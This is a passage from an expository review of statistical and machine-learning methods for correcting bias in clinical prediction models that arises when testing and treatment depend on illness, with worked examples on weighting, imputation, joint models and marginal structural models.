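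Reincke and Aghaeepour compared this model with a multi-class one, which predicts several types of cancer at once. It distinguished the cancers better and predicted them about as well. A simulation in which confounders affected several outcomes gave the same result. Multi-class models commonly turn a score *s* for each outcome *k* into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If poor health adds the same amount to a model's scores for two cancers, their relative probabilities don't change. To tell the cancers apart, the model has to use something that differs between them. That could still be a difference in care, because a referral to a gynaecologist points to ovarian cancer much as a blood culture order points to sepsis. Better specificity therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned biology.

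A correlation with another disease is not always a fault either. Inherited BRCA mutations raise the risk of both cancers, and both cancers can cause vague abdominal symptoms. The check is more convincing when the diseases have little in common except that people who have them see doctors often.

### Asking why similar patients got different treatment

The most demanding approach tries to identify the hidden confounders. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) examined intensive care databases from Boston, Amsterdam and Salzburg. Mechanical ventilation appeared to raise patients' death rate, even after adjustment for age, sex, organ failure and physiological measurements. Doctors usually ventilate patients who can't breathe adequately without help, so the researchers consider this result a nearly certain sign of unrecorded confounding.

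Their design relies on the fact that a doctor can only act on what she knows, so she must have been aware of anything missing from the record that influenced her choice of treatment. Listing every such influence would be difficult, so the researchers propose showing her two patients who look alike in the record, only one of whom was ventilated, and asking why. If both have a SOFA score of 5, she can't cite the score and may instead mention that one was struggling to breathe. If the patient who was not ventilated had a score of 10, recorded severity would be an even less likely explanation.

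Suppose half of the patients with the same record are struggling to breathe, and doctors ventilate 60% of them and 20% of the others. Then 75% of the ventilated patients were struggling, compared with 33% of the rest. In a random pair of one ventilated and one unventilated patient, there is a 50% chance that only the ventilated patient was struggling and an 8% chance that only the unventilated patient was. Plečko and colleagues prove a general version of this result for several hidden factors, provided that each makes treatment more likely and that they tend to occur together.

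Matching matters because recorded differences offer the doctor other explanations. If the treated patient is worse on *N* hidden factors and *D* recorded ones, and the doctor picks one of them at random, the chance that she names a hidden factor is:

$$\frac{N}{N + D}$$

With two hidden and three recorded differences, the chance is 40%. With no recorded differences, it is 100%.

To test the matching, the researchers used real measurements from an older release of MIMIC and ten conditions that software had extracted from clinical notes. They simulated the treatments and deaths so that they knew the true confounders, then hid the ten conditions from the matching. Pairs matched on the recorded measurements did best, along with pairs in which the untreated patient looked at least as ill as the treated one. Pairs with a similar estimated chance of treatment came next, and random pairs did worst.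 This supports the theory, but the simulation followed the theory's main assumptions and assumed that the expert noticed every relevant difference. The ten conditions also included Bloom syndrome, an extremely rare genetic disorder, probably because the software misread "BS", which doctors use for breath or bowel sounds.

For the real ventilation data, the researchers used a language model instead of doctors to find possible confounders. They trained it to predict ventilation from measurements and notes, then chose 2,000 pairs of patients whose chances of ventilation were similar based on measurements alone. For each medical condition that appeared only in the ventilated patient's notes, they deleted every mention and recalculated the prediction. If the predicted chance of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point, they counted the condition as a candidate confounder.

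Of the 20 most frequent candidates, the researchers judged 17 to be highly plausible. Eight of these were lung or breathing problems, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. The other nine were signs of infection, bleeding or injury, and heart conditions. The three less plausible candidates were pain, nausea and swelling. However, ranking by frequency favours common conditions, and a list of the most common diagnoses in intensive care might look equally plausible. Some candidates, including pneumonia and a collapsed lung, can also be complications of ventilation, so the notes must come from before the treatment.

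Ventilation still appeared harmful after adjustment for the 17 candidates, and none of the new estimates differed significantly from the first. Plečko and colleagues suspect that the notes were too incomplete, since even important conditions appeared in only a minority of patients' notes. Doctors may also never have written down the main confounders. Interviews might reveal some of these, but only if the doctors can put their reasons into words, and a doctor who ventilated a patient because he "looked tired" may not be able to say what made him look that way.

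## How can a model correct for measurement that depends on illness?

The right correction depends on what the model is for. Suppose a hospital tests lactate once a day in 900 patients, whose level is 1, and eight times a day in 100 sicker patients, whose level is 4. A model that forecasts deaths can use the difference in testing, because a patient who has eight tests a day is probably in danger. A researcher who wants to know the average patient's lactate level has to correct for that difference. The sicker patients supply 800 of the day's 1,700 results, so the average result is 2.41, although the average patient's level is 1.3.

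Sisk and colleagues report that much of the statistical work on informative observation is meant for research rather than forecasting, and treats the testing pattern as a nuisance. Their review collected methods that help a model forecast.

### Testing patterns as inputs

The review found 36 articles, and in 24 of them the method simply adds a description of the testing pattern to the model's inputs. Take a model that predicts death from blood pressure, *Z*, which staff always record, and bilirubin, *X*, which they often don't. With a missingness indicator *R*, which is 1 if nobody measured bilirubin, the model is:

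$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \beta_2 Z + \gamma R$$

The analyst still has to fill in some value of *X* for untested patients, and γ then adjusts their risk up or down. Replacing *R* with the number of bilirubin tests lets the model use their frequency as well. The other methods in the review are more elaborate:

| Method | What the model does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Missingness indicators | Adds a yes-or-no input for each test | Can double the number of inputs |
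| Counts and gaps | Adds the number of tests or the time between them | Can miss a sudden burst of testing |
| Pattern-specific models | Fits a separate model to each combination of available tests | Ten tests allow 1,024 combinations |
| Hidden-state models | Infers an unrecorded state, such as deterioration, partly from the testing rate | Complex and slow to fit |
| Joint models | Models testing and the outcome together, linked by a hidden patient factor | Slow to fit, with strong assumptions |

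Joint models may not improve predictions enough to justify the extra effort. Sisk and colleagues cite two comparisons of methods for repeated measurements, and in both, joint models predicted little better than simple summaries.

Neural networks make joint models easier to fit to large datasets. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained a network called DeepJoint, which uses blood tests from a patient's first day in intensive care to predict how long the patient will survive, when the next tests will happen and which tests they will be. They hoped that training the network to predict testing as well as survival would make it more reliable when testing habits change. GRU-D, by comparison, takes the testing pattern as an input but isn't trained to predict it.

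To check this, the researchers used 31,692 patients from an older release of MIMIC. Patients admitted at weekends who went on to do well had fewer kinds of test than similar patients admitted on weekdays. The researchers trained each type of model twice, once on weekday patients and once on the same number of weekend patients, then tested both versions on weekend patients. The concordance index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, differed by 0.011 between the two versions of DeepJoint. It differed by the same amount for a network that took missingness indicators and time gaps as ordinary inputs, by 0.016 for a network that ignored the testing pattern, and by 0.017 for a model that used test counts.

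The standard deviations of these figures are about 0.01, larger than any of the differences between them, so the ranking could easily be chance. This weakens Jeanselme and colleagues' conclusion that joint modelling makes predictions more transportable. Ignoring the testing pattern gave no clear protection against the change, which is a more useful result than the ranking. The difference between weekdays and weekends is also a mild change within one hospital. Pike's patterns from Boston had a harder test at 204 other hospitals, where they gave no clear benefit.

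Other recent networks differ in how openly they use the pattern of measurement. *MILM* (2026), which presents a method for applying language models to irregular records, is at one end and suggests that the exact timing of tests and notes may predict outcomes better than counts do. At the other end, Xiang, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding*, describe a network that uses only the recorded values, with no filled-in results or missingness indicators. It is trained by hiding some of those values and having it predict them. On MIMIC-IV it predicted death in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.867 for boosted trees and 0.864 for a similar network that marks the gaps. In a separate test, it performed worse when trained on filled-in records. Like the models that process records as tokens, this network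 can still learn from testing habits, because each value is labelled with the test it came from.

### Filling in missing results

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate, which can hide a difference in risk between tested and untested patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 20 of the 200 tested patients with normal lactate died (10%), as did 30 of the 600 untested patients (5%). If an analyst fills in a normal value for everyone untested, the model can't distinguish the two groups and gives them all a risk of 6.25%. Adding a missingness indicator lets the model give the tested patients with normal lactate a risk of 10% and the untested patients a risk of 5%.

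The indicator is useful only if results can also be missing when doctors use the model. QRISK3, for example, accepts patients with no cholesterol result. If a hospital requires a lactate test before it calculates a score, the indicator will never mark a result as missing, and Groenwold's simulation showed how inaccurate predictions can then become.

Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, compared two kinds of imputation in 864 simulated situations, each with 200 datasets of 10,000 patients. Regression imputation fills in each missing value with one estimate from an equation. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each missing one, fits the model to each completed dataset and averages the results. Multiple imputation is harder to use at the bedside because it generally needs the original patients' data as well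 as the finished model.

A further choice is whether the estimates should depend on the outcome. A patient who died probably had a higher lactate than one who survived, so using the outcome gives better estimates while analysts are building the model. But nobody knows the outcome when the model makes a forecast. The simulation supports these rules:

- If every value will be available in use, multiple imputation should use the outcome during development and regression imputation should not.
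- If values may be missing in use, analysts should leave the outcome out during development too, so that both stages fill gaps in the same way.

In the second case, regression imputation and missingness indicators sometimes beat multiple imputation, but only slightly. Indicators were harmful when the outcome itself affected whether a value was missing. The simulation also assumed that the reasons for missing data stayed the same after development, the assumption most likely to fail in a hospital. A later simulation of falls in older adults, *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, found no overall benefit from indicators. However, its imputation of yes-or-no variables was barely better than guessing, so it may not have tested the indicators fairly.

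For example, *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* plans a model of heart disease after childbirth and sorts its inputs by whether they will be missing when the model is used. The team adds missingness indicators for blood pressure and cholesterol, because a doctor's decision to measure them may be informative. For inputs that should always be available, it fills in missing values with multiple imputation. If a diagnosis such as diabetes is missing, the team assumes that the woman doesn't have it. That assumption is reasonable for a woman who sees doctors often, but one who seldom does could have undiagnosed diabetes.

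### Adjusting for the number of visits

Incomplete diagnoses can make unrelated diseases look related. Suppose two diseases each affect 20% of people, independently of each other. Half the population sees doctors often, and their records contain every case. The other half rarely does, and their records contain a quarter of the cases. Among people with the first disease on record, 17% also have the second on record, compared with 12% of everyone else. The association disappears if an analyst compares only people who see doctors equally often.

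Goldstein and colleagues argued in 2016 for adjusting for the number of visits, using simulations and records from Duke University's health system. According to Healthcare Economist's summary, adjustment helped most for conditions that records capture poorly. In one study Goldstein and colleagues cite, diagnosis codes identified 83.1% of metastatic cancers but only 9.3% of cases of weight loss. The number of visits can also stand in for general ill health that no code describes.

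The same adjustment can create an association. Suppose half of 1,000 people are ill and half live near a clinic, with no link between the two. People visit often if they are ill, live nearby or both:

| Frequent visitors | People | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Live near the clinic | 500 | 250 (50%) |
| Live far away | 250 | 250 (100%) |

Among frequent visitors to a clinic, living nearby seems to halve the risk of illness, because people from far away come only when they are ill. If people who live nearby are also more likely to get a flu vaccine, a useless vaccine will seem to protect frequent visitors. Epidemiologists call a variable like visit count a collider, because arrows from two causes meet there in a causal diagram. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* points out that researchers often select on it without noticing, since people who never use a health service aren't in its records.

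Goldstein and colleagues judged that this bias is usually smaller than the confounding that the adjustment removes. That is probably a fair default for poorly recorded diagnoses, but whether it holds depends on why people visit. *Leveraging health records to identify diagnoses associated with recurrent pregnancy loss* reports that the effect of adjusting for visits differed between two hospitals. At Stanford, patients with repeated pregnancy loss had a median of 31 visits and the comparison group had 14, and adjusting for visits weakened many of the associations. At the University of California, San Francisco, the medians were 42.5 and 41, and adjustment changed little. The researchers kept the unadjusted figures as their main results because frequent visits could be a cause or a consequence of the diagnoses.

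An outside benchmark can help analysts choose a correction method. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* found that the association between asthma and diabetes in young adults was much stronger in hospital records than in health surveys. Missing-data and causal methods both weakened the association, and the causal methods brought it closest to the survey results.

### Weighting each result by the testing rate

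Inverse intensity weighting deals directly with the lactate example. It counts each result in proportion to how seldom staff test patients like that one. The sicker patients have eight tests a day, so each of their results counts as an eighth:

$$\frac{900 \times 1 + 800 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times 4}{900 + 800 \times \tfrac{1}{8}} = \frac{1{,}300}{1{,}000} = 1.3$$

To see why this works in general, let *h* be a patient's recorded history and λ(*h*) the rate at which staff test patients with that history. In a short time *dt*, the chance of a test is λ(*h*)*dt*. Let *dN* be 1 if a test happens and 0 if not, and let *Y* be the patient's lactate at that moment. If each result has a weight of 1/λ(*h*), then on average:

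$$E\!\left[\frac{Y\,dN}{\lambda(h)}\right] = E\!\left[\frac{E[Y \mid h]\;\lambda(h)\,dt}{\lambda(h)}\right] = E[Y]\,dt$$

The testing rate cancels, leaving the average over patients instead of the average over results. But the first step is valid only if, among patients with the same recorded history, staff are no more likely to test those whose lactate is currently high. This assumption, called sampling at random, allows staff to respond to anything in the record, such as yesterday's lactate or a falling blood pressure, but not to anything outside it that also reflects the patient's lactate.

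The assumption fails when staff order tests because of bedside impressions they don't record. Suppose they test the 100 sicker patients more often because their skin is mottled, but all 1,000 patients looked alike in the record on admission. An analyst who estimates testing rates from the admission data will get 1.7 tests a day for everyone, so every result will have the same weight and the average will stay at 2.41. If 50 of the 100 sicker patients can be identified from the record, weighting lowers the average only to 2.03.

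Adding each patient's earlier tests to the history would help, because someone who has had four lactate tests since the morning will probably have more. It can't help with the first test after a nurse notices mottled skin. As with the chest X-rays in the heart disease study, the records alone can't show whether the assumption holds.

If staff never test a certain kind of patient, those patients have a testing rate of zero, and no weight can correct for their absence. Other patients just happen to have no results. Zhang, Heath and colleagues (2025), in *Omitting patients with no follow-up leads to bias*, warn against dropping them from the analysis, which is easy to do by accident because they have no rows in a table of results. Stefan and Pullenayegum (2026), in *Inverse‐Intensity‐Weighted Generalized Estimating Equations With Irregularly Measured Longitudinal Data and Informative Dropout*,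 show that the standard method can also be biased when illness makes people leave a study. Their extension of the method greatly reduced this bias in simulations.

Vader, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Informed presence in electronic health record data*, studied whether steroids were associated with cytomegalovirus, a common infection after transplants, in the blood of 271 children with transplanted organs. Doctors tested some children much more often than others, so the researchers applied weighting. Without weighting, the infection rate was 1.83 times as high with steroids as without them (95% interval 1.02 to 3.28). With weighting, it was 1.37 times as high (0.73 to 2.57). The researchers expected the ratio to fall, but the intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from this study which figure is closer to the truth. Steroid treatment may also depend on illness, and correcting for that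 requires a separate set of weights.

### TESAR-CDE

In 2023, most neural networks that forecast treatment outcomes over time assumed that doctors observe patients at regular or completely random times. In *Accounting For Informative Sampling When Learning to Forecast Treatment Outcomes Over Time*, Vanderschueren, Curth and colleagues (2023) added inverse intensity weighting to one of these networks to create TESAR-CDE. The network tracks a patient's state continuously between observations. It predicts both the outcome and the chance that the outcome will be observed, and errors on unlikely observations count for more during training.

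They tested it on simulated lung cancer patients. Each patient got chemotherapy followed by radiotherapy, or both together, at random, so that treatment caused no confounding. The chance of measuring the tumour on a given day depended on its average diameter *D* over the previous 15 days, in centimetres:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\,(D/13\,-\,1/2)}}$$

With γ = 0, every patient has a 50% chance of being measured each day. With γ = 6, the chance is 7% for a tumour of 1 cm and 93% for one of 12 cm, so a measurement of the small tumour gets about 13 times the weight of a measurement of the large one. The researchers trained the networks on 200 patients and tested them on another 200, whose tumours they could see every day.

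As γ rose, the unweighted network's forecasts got worse, and TESAR-CDE did better. The best version used one network for both predictions. A version with two separately trained networks did worse when γ was very high, because a few rare observations had very large weights. When all patients had fewer measurements, this version did worse than no weighting. Weighting also did not help when testing depended only on characteristics unrelated to the tumour, as with a healthy but anxious patient who visits often. Uneven testing therefore needs correcting only if its causes also affect the outcome.

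The simulation favoured the method because testing depended on tumour size and not on anything the network couldn't learn about. Vanderschueren and colleagues acknowledge that an unrecorded cause of both testing and outcome would violate their assumption, and leave that case to later work. *Beyond the ATE* (2025), which models how treatment effects vary with dose and time, makes the same assumption for data with non-random measurement times, so the difficulty with bedside impressions remains.

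### A hidden factor behind visits and results

Joint models allow for some unrecorded causes. *Intercept Estimation of Semi‐Parametric Joint Models in the Context of Longitudinal Data* notes that weighting assumes the recorded history explains any link between visits and results, whereas joint models do not. They instead give each patient a hidden factor *U*, such as frailty, that affects both.

Yang, Shi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects*, add a further step, because most visits don't include any particular test. Even among patients with at least one glucose result in their American data, the typical patient had glucose measured at only 9.1% of visits. In simplified form, their model, GIVEHR, has three equations for a patient *i* with recorded characteristics *x*:

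$$\text{visit rate}_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,e^{\gamma x_i + \sigma U_i}$$

$$P(\text{test at a visit}) = \Phi(\alpha x_i + \delta U_i)$$

$$Y_i(t) = \beta_0(t) + \beta x_i + \theta U_i + \varepsilon_i(t)$$

The function Φ turns any number into a probability. Across patients, *U* follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If σ and θ are both positive, frail patients visit more often and have higher results. Suppose for a moment that every visit includes the test. Frail patients then supply more of the results, and the average *U* per result is no longer zero:

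$$\frac{E[U e^{\sigma U}]}{E[e^{\sigma U}]} = \sigma$$

The average result is therefore too high by θσ. With σ = 0.7, a patient one standard deviation frailer than average visits about twice as often. If that patient's results are also 2 units higher, the average result is 1.4 units too high. GIVEHR uses the pattern of visits and tests to estimate how strongly *U* affects each process, then uses those estimates to correct the results.

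The team compared GIVEHR with 20 existing methods in 16 simulated situations. In one of them, a hidden factor influenced visits, and another part of the model made testing depend on it as well. The methods had to estimate a difference of −0.50 between two groups:

| Method | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Standard model that ignores visits and testing | −0.31 |
| Correction for visits only | 0.01 to 0.17 |
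| Imputation, then correction for visits | about −0.24 |
| EHRJoint, with no hidden factor in testing | −0.18 |
| GIVEHR | −0.50 |

Correcting only for visits was worse than not correcting at all, because it made the difference vanish or change direction. These methods assume that every visit produces a result, so the effects of selective testing appear as effects of visiting. An analyst who uses inverse intensity weighting should model the rate of tests, as in the lactate example, not just the rate of visits.

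GIVEHR scored almost perfectly partly because its developers designed the simulation around a hidden factor like the one in their model. When visits depended on the patient's previous result, its error in one situation was 0.33, still below the standard model's 1.07. In an easier situation, averaging each patient's results had a smaller typical error than GIVEHR (0.11 against 0.18) because it had fewer quantities to estimate.

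Yang and colleagues also applied GIVEHR to 206,013 participants in All of Us, an American research programme, to study how neighbourhood income relates to HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. A standard model associated each standard deviation of extra income with an 11% lower HbA1c, and GIVEHR with a 22% lower one. The larger figure is hard to believe, because it means a fairly ordinary difference in neighbourhood income would take someone from 7.0%, which indicates diabetes, to about 5.4%, which is normal. The true figure is unknown, so the size of the correction is not evidence that it is right.

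The hidden factor in GIVEHR also stays the same throughout a patient's record. This may suit frailty or poor access to a clinic, and the team recommends the model mainly for outpatients. A nurse's worry about mottled skin can begin at noon and be gone by evening. Some hidden-state models in Sisk and colleagues' review do allow such changes. One moves each patient between four states, from stable to deteriorating, and gives each state *k* its own testing rate:

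$$\lambda_k(t) = \mu_k + \alpha_k \sum_m e^{-\beta_k (t - t_m)}$$

Here μ is the usual rate in that state, and each earlier test at time *t*ₘ raises the rate for a while. The model can infer from a burst of tests that a patient has probably got worse, even if nobody recorded why. But it assumes that closer monitoring means a less stable patient. It could easily be wrong about people with diabetic emergencies, who had some of the most frequent blood tests in the eICU database but very few deaths.

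## How can a model correct for treatment that depends on illness?

Developers can't correct a model for treatment until they decide which risk it should predict. In the earlier example of 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild patients, doctors treated 80% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones, and the treatment cut deaths by a quarter. These patients have three different risks of death:

| | Severe | Mild | All |
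|---|---|---|---|
| Under usual care | 32% | 4.9% | 18.4% |
| If untreated | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| If treated | 30% | 3.75% | 16.9% |

The risk under usual care, in the first row, mixes the other two risks in proportions that depend on which patients doctors treat. The other two rows are predictions under intervention. A doctor who mistook the first row for the untreated risk would think that treating a severe patient lowers the risk only from 32% to 30%, when the true drop is from 40% to 30%.

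There are more possible targets when patients can start treatment later. van Geloven and colleagues calculated several for a 50-year-old starting dialysis, using data on 2,045 Dutch patients and a deliberately simple model:

| Outcome within ten years | Probability |
|---|---|
| Death, with transplants as available in recent years | 43% |
| Death before getting a transplant | 34% |
| Death, if nobody got a transplant | 59% to 62% |
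| Still alive without a transplant | 5% |

All four answer sensible questions, but it is often unclear which one a published model answers. The paper cites a review of 16 models of death on dialysis. Follow-up ended at transplant in five models, deaths after transplant were counted in three, transplanted patients were excluded from three, and the approach was not reported for five.

### Three shortcuts

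The simplest approach is to leave treatment out of the model, which then predicts risk under usual care. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, explain why this prediction is a poor guide to treatment. Patients at high risk under usual care wouldn't necessarily benefit from more aggressive treatment. Good treatment may be the reason a patient's risk is low, as with the asthma patients, so a low risk doesn't show that the patient can go without it.

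Dropping the treated patients can make a model underestimate untreated risk, because the patients who remain are less ill on average. In the example, 1,100 remain, most of them mild, and 11.4% of them die, compared with 22.5% if all 2,000 went untreated. A model given everyone's severity would still predict the correct untreated risk for both mild and severe patients. But a model given only a blood test that classifies 80% of patients correctly would predict a risk of 21.5% for those who test severe, when their untreated risk is 33%.

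Some developers do the reverse and use only treated patients. *The risks of risk assessment* cites a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes on ECMO machines. All 58 used only patients who had ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. A model built this way has no data on what happens without ECMO.

Adding treatment as an ordinary input lets a user compare predictions with and without it, but the difference is not the treatment's effect. PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease, gives one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the drug entry to "no" lowers her predicted risk to 8%. This is not a reason for her to stop taking the drugs, because a history of high blood pressure, which is not in the model, probably led doctors to prescribe them and also raised her risk.

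An input can also mislead when the model adjusts for the input's consequences. In a British model of death from covid-19, current smokers had a lower risk than non-smokers, probably in part because the model also adjusted for lung disease, which smoking causes. The model's developers warned against interpreting this result causally, but French policy-makers nearly excluded smokers from measures to protect vulnerable people.

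### Weighting patients by their chance of treatment

Inverse probability weighting keeps all the patients and weights each by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. A treated patient with severe illness who had an 80% chance of treatment gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. A treated patient with mild illness who had a 10% chance gets a weight of 10. Test results can be weighted by the inverse of the testing rate in the same way.

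| | Patients | Deaths | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 800 | 240 | 1.25 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 3.75 | 10 | 1,000 | 37.5 |
| Severe, untreated | 200 | 80 | 5 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Mild, untreated | 900 | 45 | 1.11 | 1,000 | 50 |

After weighting, each treatment group represents 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild patients. Mortality is 337.5 out of 2,000 (16.9%) with treatment and 450 out of 2,000 (22.5%) without it, which matches the true reduction of a quarter. Before weighting, mortality was 27.1% with treatment and 11.4% without it.

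To see why this works in general, let *A* be 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and let *e*(*x*) be the chance of treatment for a patient with recorded characteristics *x*. *Y* is 1 if the patient dies, and *Y*¹ is what would happen to the same patient with treatment. Then:

$$E\!\left[\frac{A\,Y}{e(x)}\right] = E\!\left[\frac{e(x)\,E[Y^1 \mid x]}{e(x)}\right] = E[Y^1]$$

The chance of treatment cancels, leaving the average outcome if everyone had the treatment. This requires three assumptions:

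- Exchangeability: among patients with the same *x*, doctors' choices have nothing further to do with how patients would fare.
- Positivity: patients of every kind have some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of going without.
- Consistency: "treated" means the same thing for everyone, so the recorded outcome is the one that the treatment in question would produce.

If exchangeability fails, weighting can leave most of the bias in place. Weighting by the 80% accurate blood test instead of true severity leaves an apparent harm of 11.1 percentage points, the same as adjusting for the test did.

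If positivity nearly fails, the estimate depends on very few people. Suppose doctors treated only 1% of the mild patients. Ten treated patients would then represent all 1,000, each with a weight of 100. Estimated mortality with treatment would be 15% if none of the ten died and 20% if one did.

Weighting can also produce forecasts for individuals. The analyst fits a prediction model to the weighted patients, with treatment and the other predictors as inputs, and then sets treatment to yes or no for a new patient.

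### When treatment changes the next decision

Doctors make many treatment decisions during a hospital stay, and a patient's condition is both a result of earlier treatment and a reason for later treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients look alike at nine in the morning, and doctors give half of them a drug. By noon, 125 of the 500 treated patients have low blood pressure, compared with 250 of the 500 untreated patients. Doctors then give the drug to 80% of patients with low pressure and 20% of those with normal pressure. Among patients who don't get the drug at noon, 40% of those with low pressure and 10% of those with normal pressure die, whether or not they got it at nine.

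What would the morning dose achieve if nobody got the drug at noon?

| Method | Deaths with morning dose | Deaths without it | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare patients who got nothing at noon | 12.3% | 16.0% | 3.7 points |
| Compare patients with the same noon pressure | 10% or 40% | 10% or 40% | None |
| Weight by the chance of getting nothing at noon | 17.5% | 25.0% | 7.5 points |

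The first method uses mostly patients who were doing well at noon, so both death rates are too low. The second hides the whole benefit, because the morning dose helps by preventing low pressure. Weighting gives the right answer by counting each untreated patient with low pressure five times and each with normal pressure 1.25 times, which restores the mix of patients at noon without holding their pressure fixed.

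Marginal structural models extend this to any number of decisions. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, apply them to prediction. They multiply together one factor for each time *k*, where *a* is the treatment the patient actually got and *x*₀ is what was known at the time of prediction:

$$w = \prod_k \frac{P(A_k = a_k \mid \text{earlier treatment},\ x_0)}{P(A_k = a_k \mid \text{earlier treatment},\ x_0, \dots, x_k)}$$

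The top line keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. A patient whose later measurements had no influence on treatment gets a weight of 1. The analyst then fits a model to the weighted patients:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_x x_0 + \sum_k \beta_k A_k$$

Setting every *A* to 0 gives the risk if the patient never starts treatment. The later measurements affect the weights but are not inputs, so the model can forecast risk before they are known.

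The g-formula gets the same result by modelling how patients change instead of how doctors choose. Without the morning dose, half of the patients have low pressure at noon, so their risk with no drug at all is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%, or 25%. In general, for two decisions:

$$P(\text{death under } a_0, a_1 \mid x_0) = \sum_{x_1} P(\text{death} \mid x_0, x_1, a_0, a_1)\,P(x_1 \mid x_0, a_0)$$

With hundreds of variables and many hours, there are too many possible paths to add up, so analysts simulate many futures under the chosen treatment and count the deaths. The g-formula needs the same three assumptions as weighting, plus an accurate model of how patients progress.

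### Statins, smoking and blood pressure

Sperrin and colleagues tested four approaches on simulated patients, half of whom were on treatment at each of two times. They compared how many patients each approach predicted would have a risk above 40% without treatment, a threshold a hospital might use to decide whom to treat. In one scenario, the share was 29.2% with the marginal structural model, 15.1% with a model that included treatment at the start as an input, 14.9% with one that left out patients already on treatment, and 2.9% with one that ignored treatment. The simulated data included every reason for treatment, so the marginal structural model may perform less well on real records, where some reasons may be missing.

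They then predicted heart disease and stroke in 2,974,812 British patients who were not taking statins at the start. The marginal structural model gave 26.2% of them a ten-year risk above 10%, compared with 22.6% for a model that ignored later statin use. Statin use probably explains only a small part of this difference, because fewer than 6% of patients started statins and the estimated reduction in the odds of disease was about 10%. The weights also corrected for patients who left the database, which may have mattered more.

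The marginal structural model also predicted better among patients who never started statins. This test is weaker than it looks, because those patients are a selected group. Dropping treated patients is a poor way to estimate untreated risk for the same reason.

Another option is to multiply an ordinary forecast by a treatment effect from elsewhere, such as a randomized trial. Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, used the PREDICT data from New Zealand to compare this with weighting and with changing an input to the model. Patients with high blood pressure had a median five-year risk of 4.9%. The causal estimates of their risk after lowering their blood pressure ranged from 3.2% to 4.5%, a relative reduction of anywhere from about a third to less than a tenth. Smokers had a median risk of 3.9%. Changing their entry to "ex-smoker" gave 2.5%, while the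 causal estimates were as high as 2.8%.

Informative observation also complicated the weighting. To see who had stopped smoking or started a drug, Lin and colleagues needed a second visit within two years, and only 110,250 of the 453,451 patients had one. Among those who returned, 29% had diabetes, compared with 5% of the rest. The researchers added weights for the chance of returning, but those weights can account only for recorded reasons for a visit.

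### Networks that hide who had treatment

Several neural networks for predicting treatment outcomes try to remove confounding from the learned representation itself. One part of the network compresses the record, a second predicts the outcome under each treatment, and a third, the adversary, tries to guess from the representation which treatment the patient got. Training adjusts the first part to minimize:

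$$L = L_{\text{outcome}} - \lambda\,L_{\text{adversary}}$$

Here each *L* is a prediction error, so the network does best when it predicts outcomes well and the adversary predicts treatment badly. If the adversary can't do better than chance, treated and untreated patients look alike, as they would in a randomized trial.

Severity is often what distinguishes treated from untreated patients. In the example of 2,000 patients, an adversary given severity could classify treatment correctly 85% of the time, by labeling severe patients "treated" and mild ones "untreated". Without severity, it would be right only 55% of the time. To fully defeat the adversary, a network would therefore have to erase severity. It would then predict 27.1% mortality with treatment and 11.4% without, the same confounded figures it was supposed to correct. Weighting also makes the groups alike, but it keeps each patient's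 severity available for the prediction. In practice, the outcome error tends to keep the network from erasing so much.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine*, studied this trade-off and proposed a gentler method. At each training step, it draws small random samples of treated and untreated patients and reduces the difference between them. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy:

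$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(b,b')] + E[k(c,c')] - 2E[k(b,c)]$$

The function *k* measures how similar two representations are. The representations *b* and *b*′ come from treated patients, and *c* and *c*′ come from untreated ones. The discrepancy is zero when patients are, on average, as similar to the other group as to their own.

The researchers tested how much information balancing erases by trying to reconstruct the original measurements of intensive care patients in MIMIC from their representations. Compared with reconstructions from a network without balancing, those from the adversarial method explained 9 percentage points less of the variation in blood oxygen and 11 points less in glucose. With the new method, the reductions were 4 points for blood oxygen and 1 point for glucose.

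For Boston patients, the choice of method made almost no difference to predictions of blood pressure six hours ahead. With the best of three network designs, the typical error was 5.22 with adversarial balancing and 5.21 with the new method. When the researchers applied the same networks to patients in Amsterdam, the errors were 13.65 and 12.87. Both datasets included only stays of 30 to 60 hours, and nobody could select patients that way at the time of prediction.

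These errors concern the treatment that patients actually had, so they can't show whether the method reduced confounding. The researchers tested that with simulated tumours, where they knew the outcome under every treatment. With very strong confounding, the average error was 4.15 with adversarial balancing, 3.23 with the new method and 3.26 with no balancing. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from dropping adversarial balancing, and very little from the new method. The simulation gave the networks the information that determined treatment, so a network that predicted outcomes well could adjust for it without balancing. If a doctor's reason for choosing a treatment is missing from the record, changing the representation can't recover it.

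### Reasons that appear only in the notes

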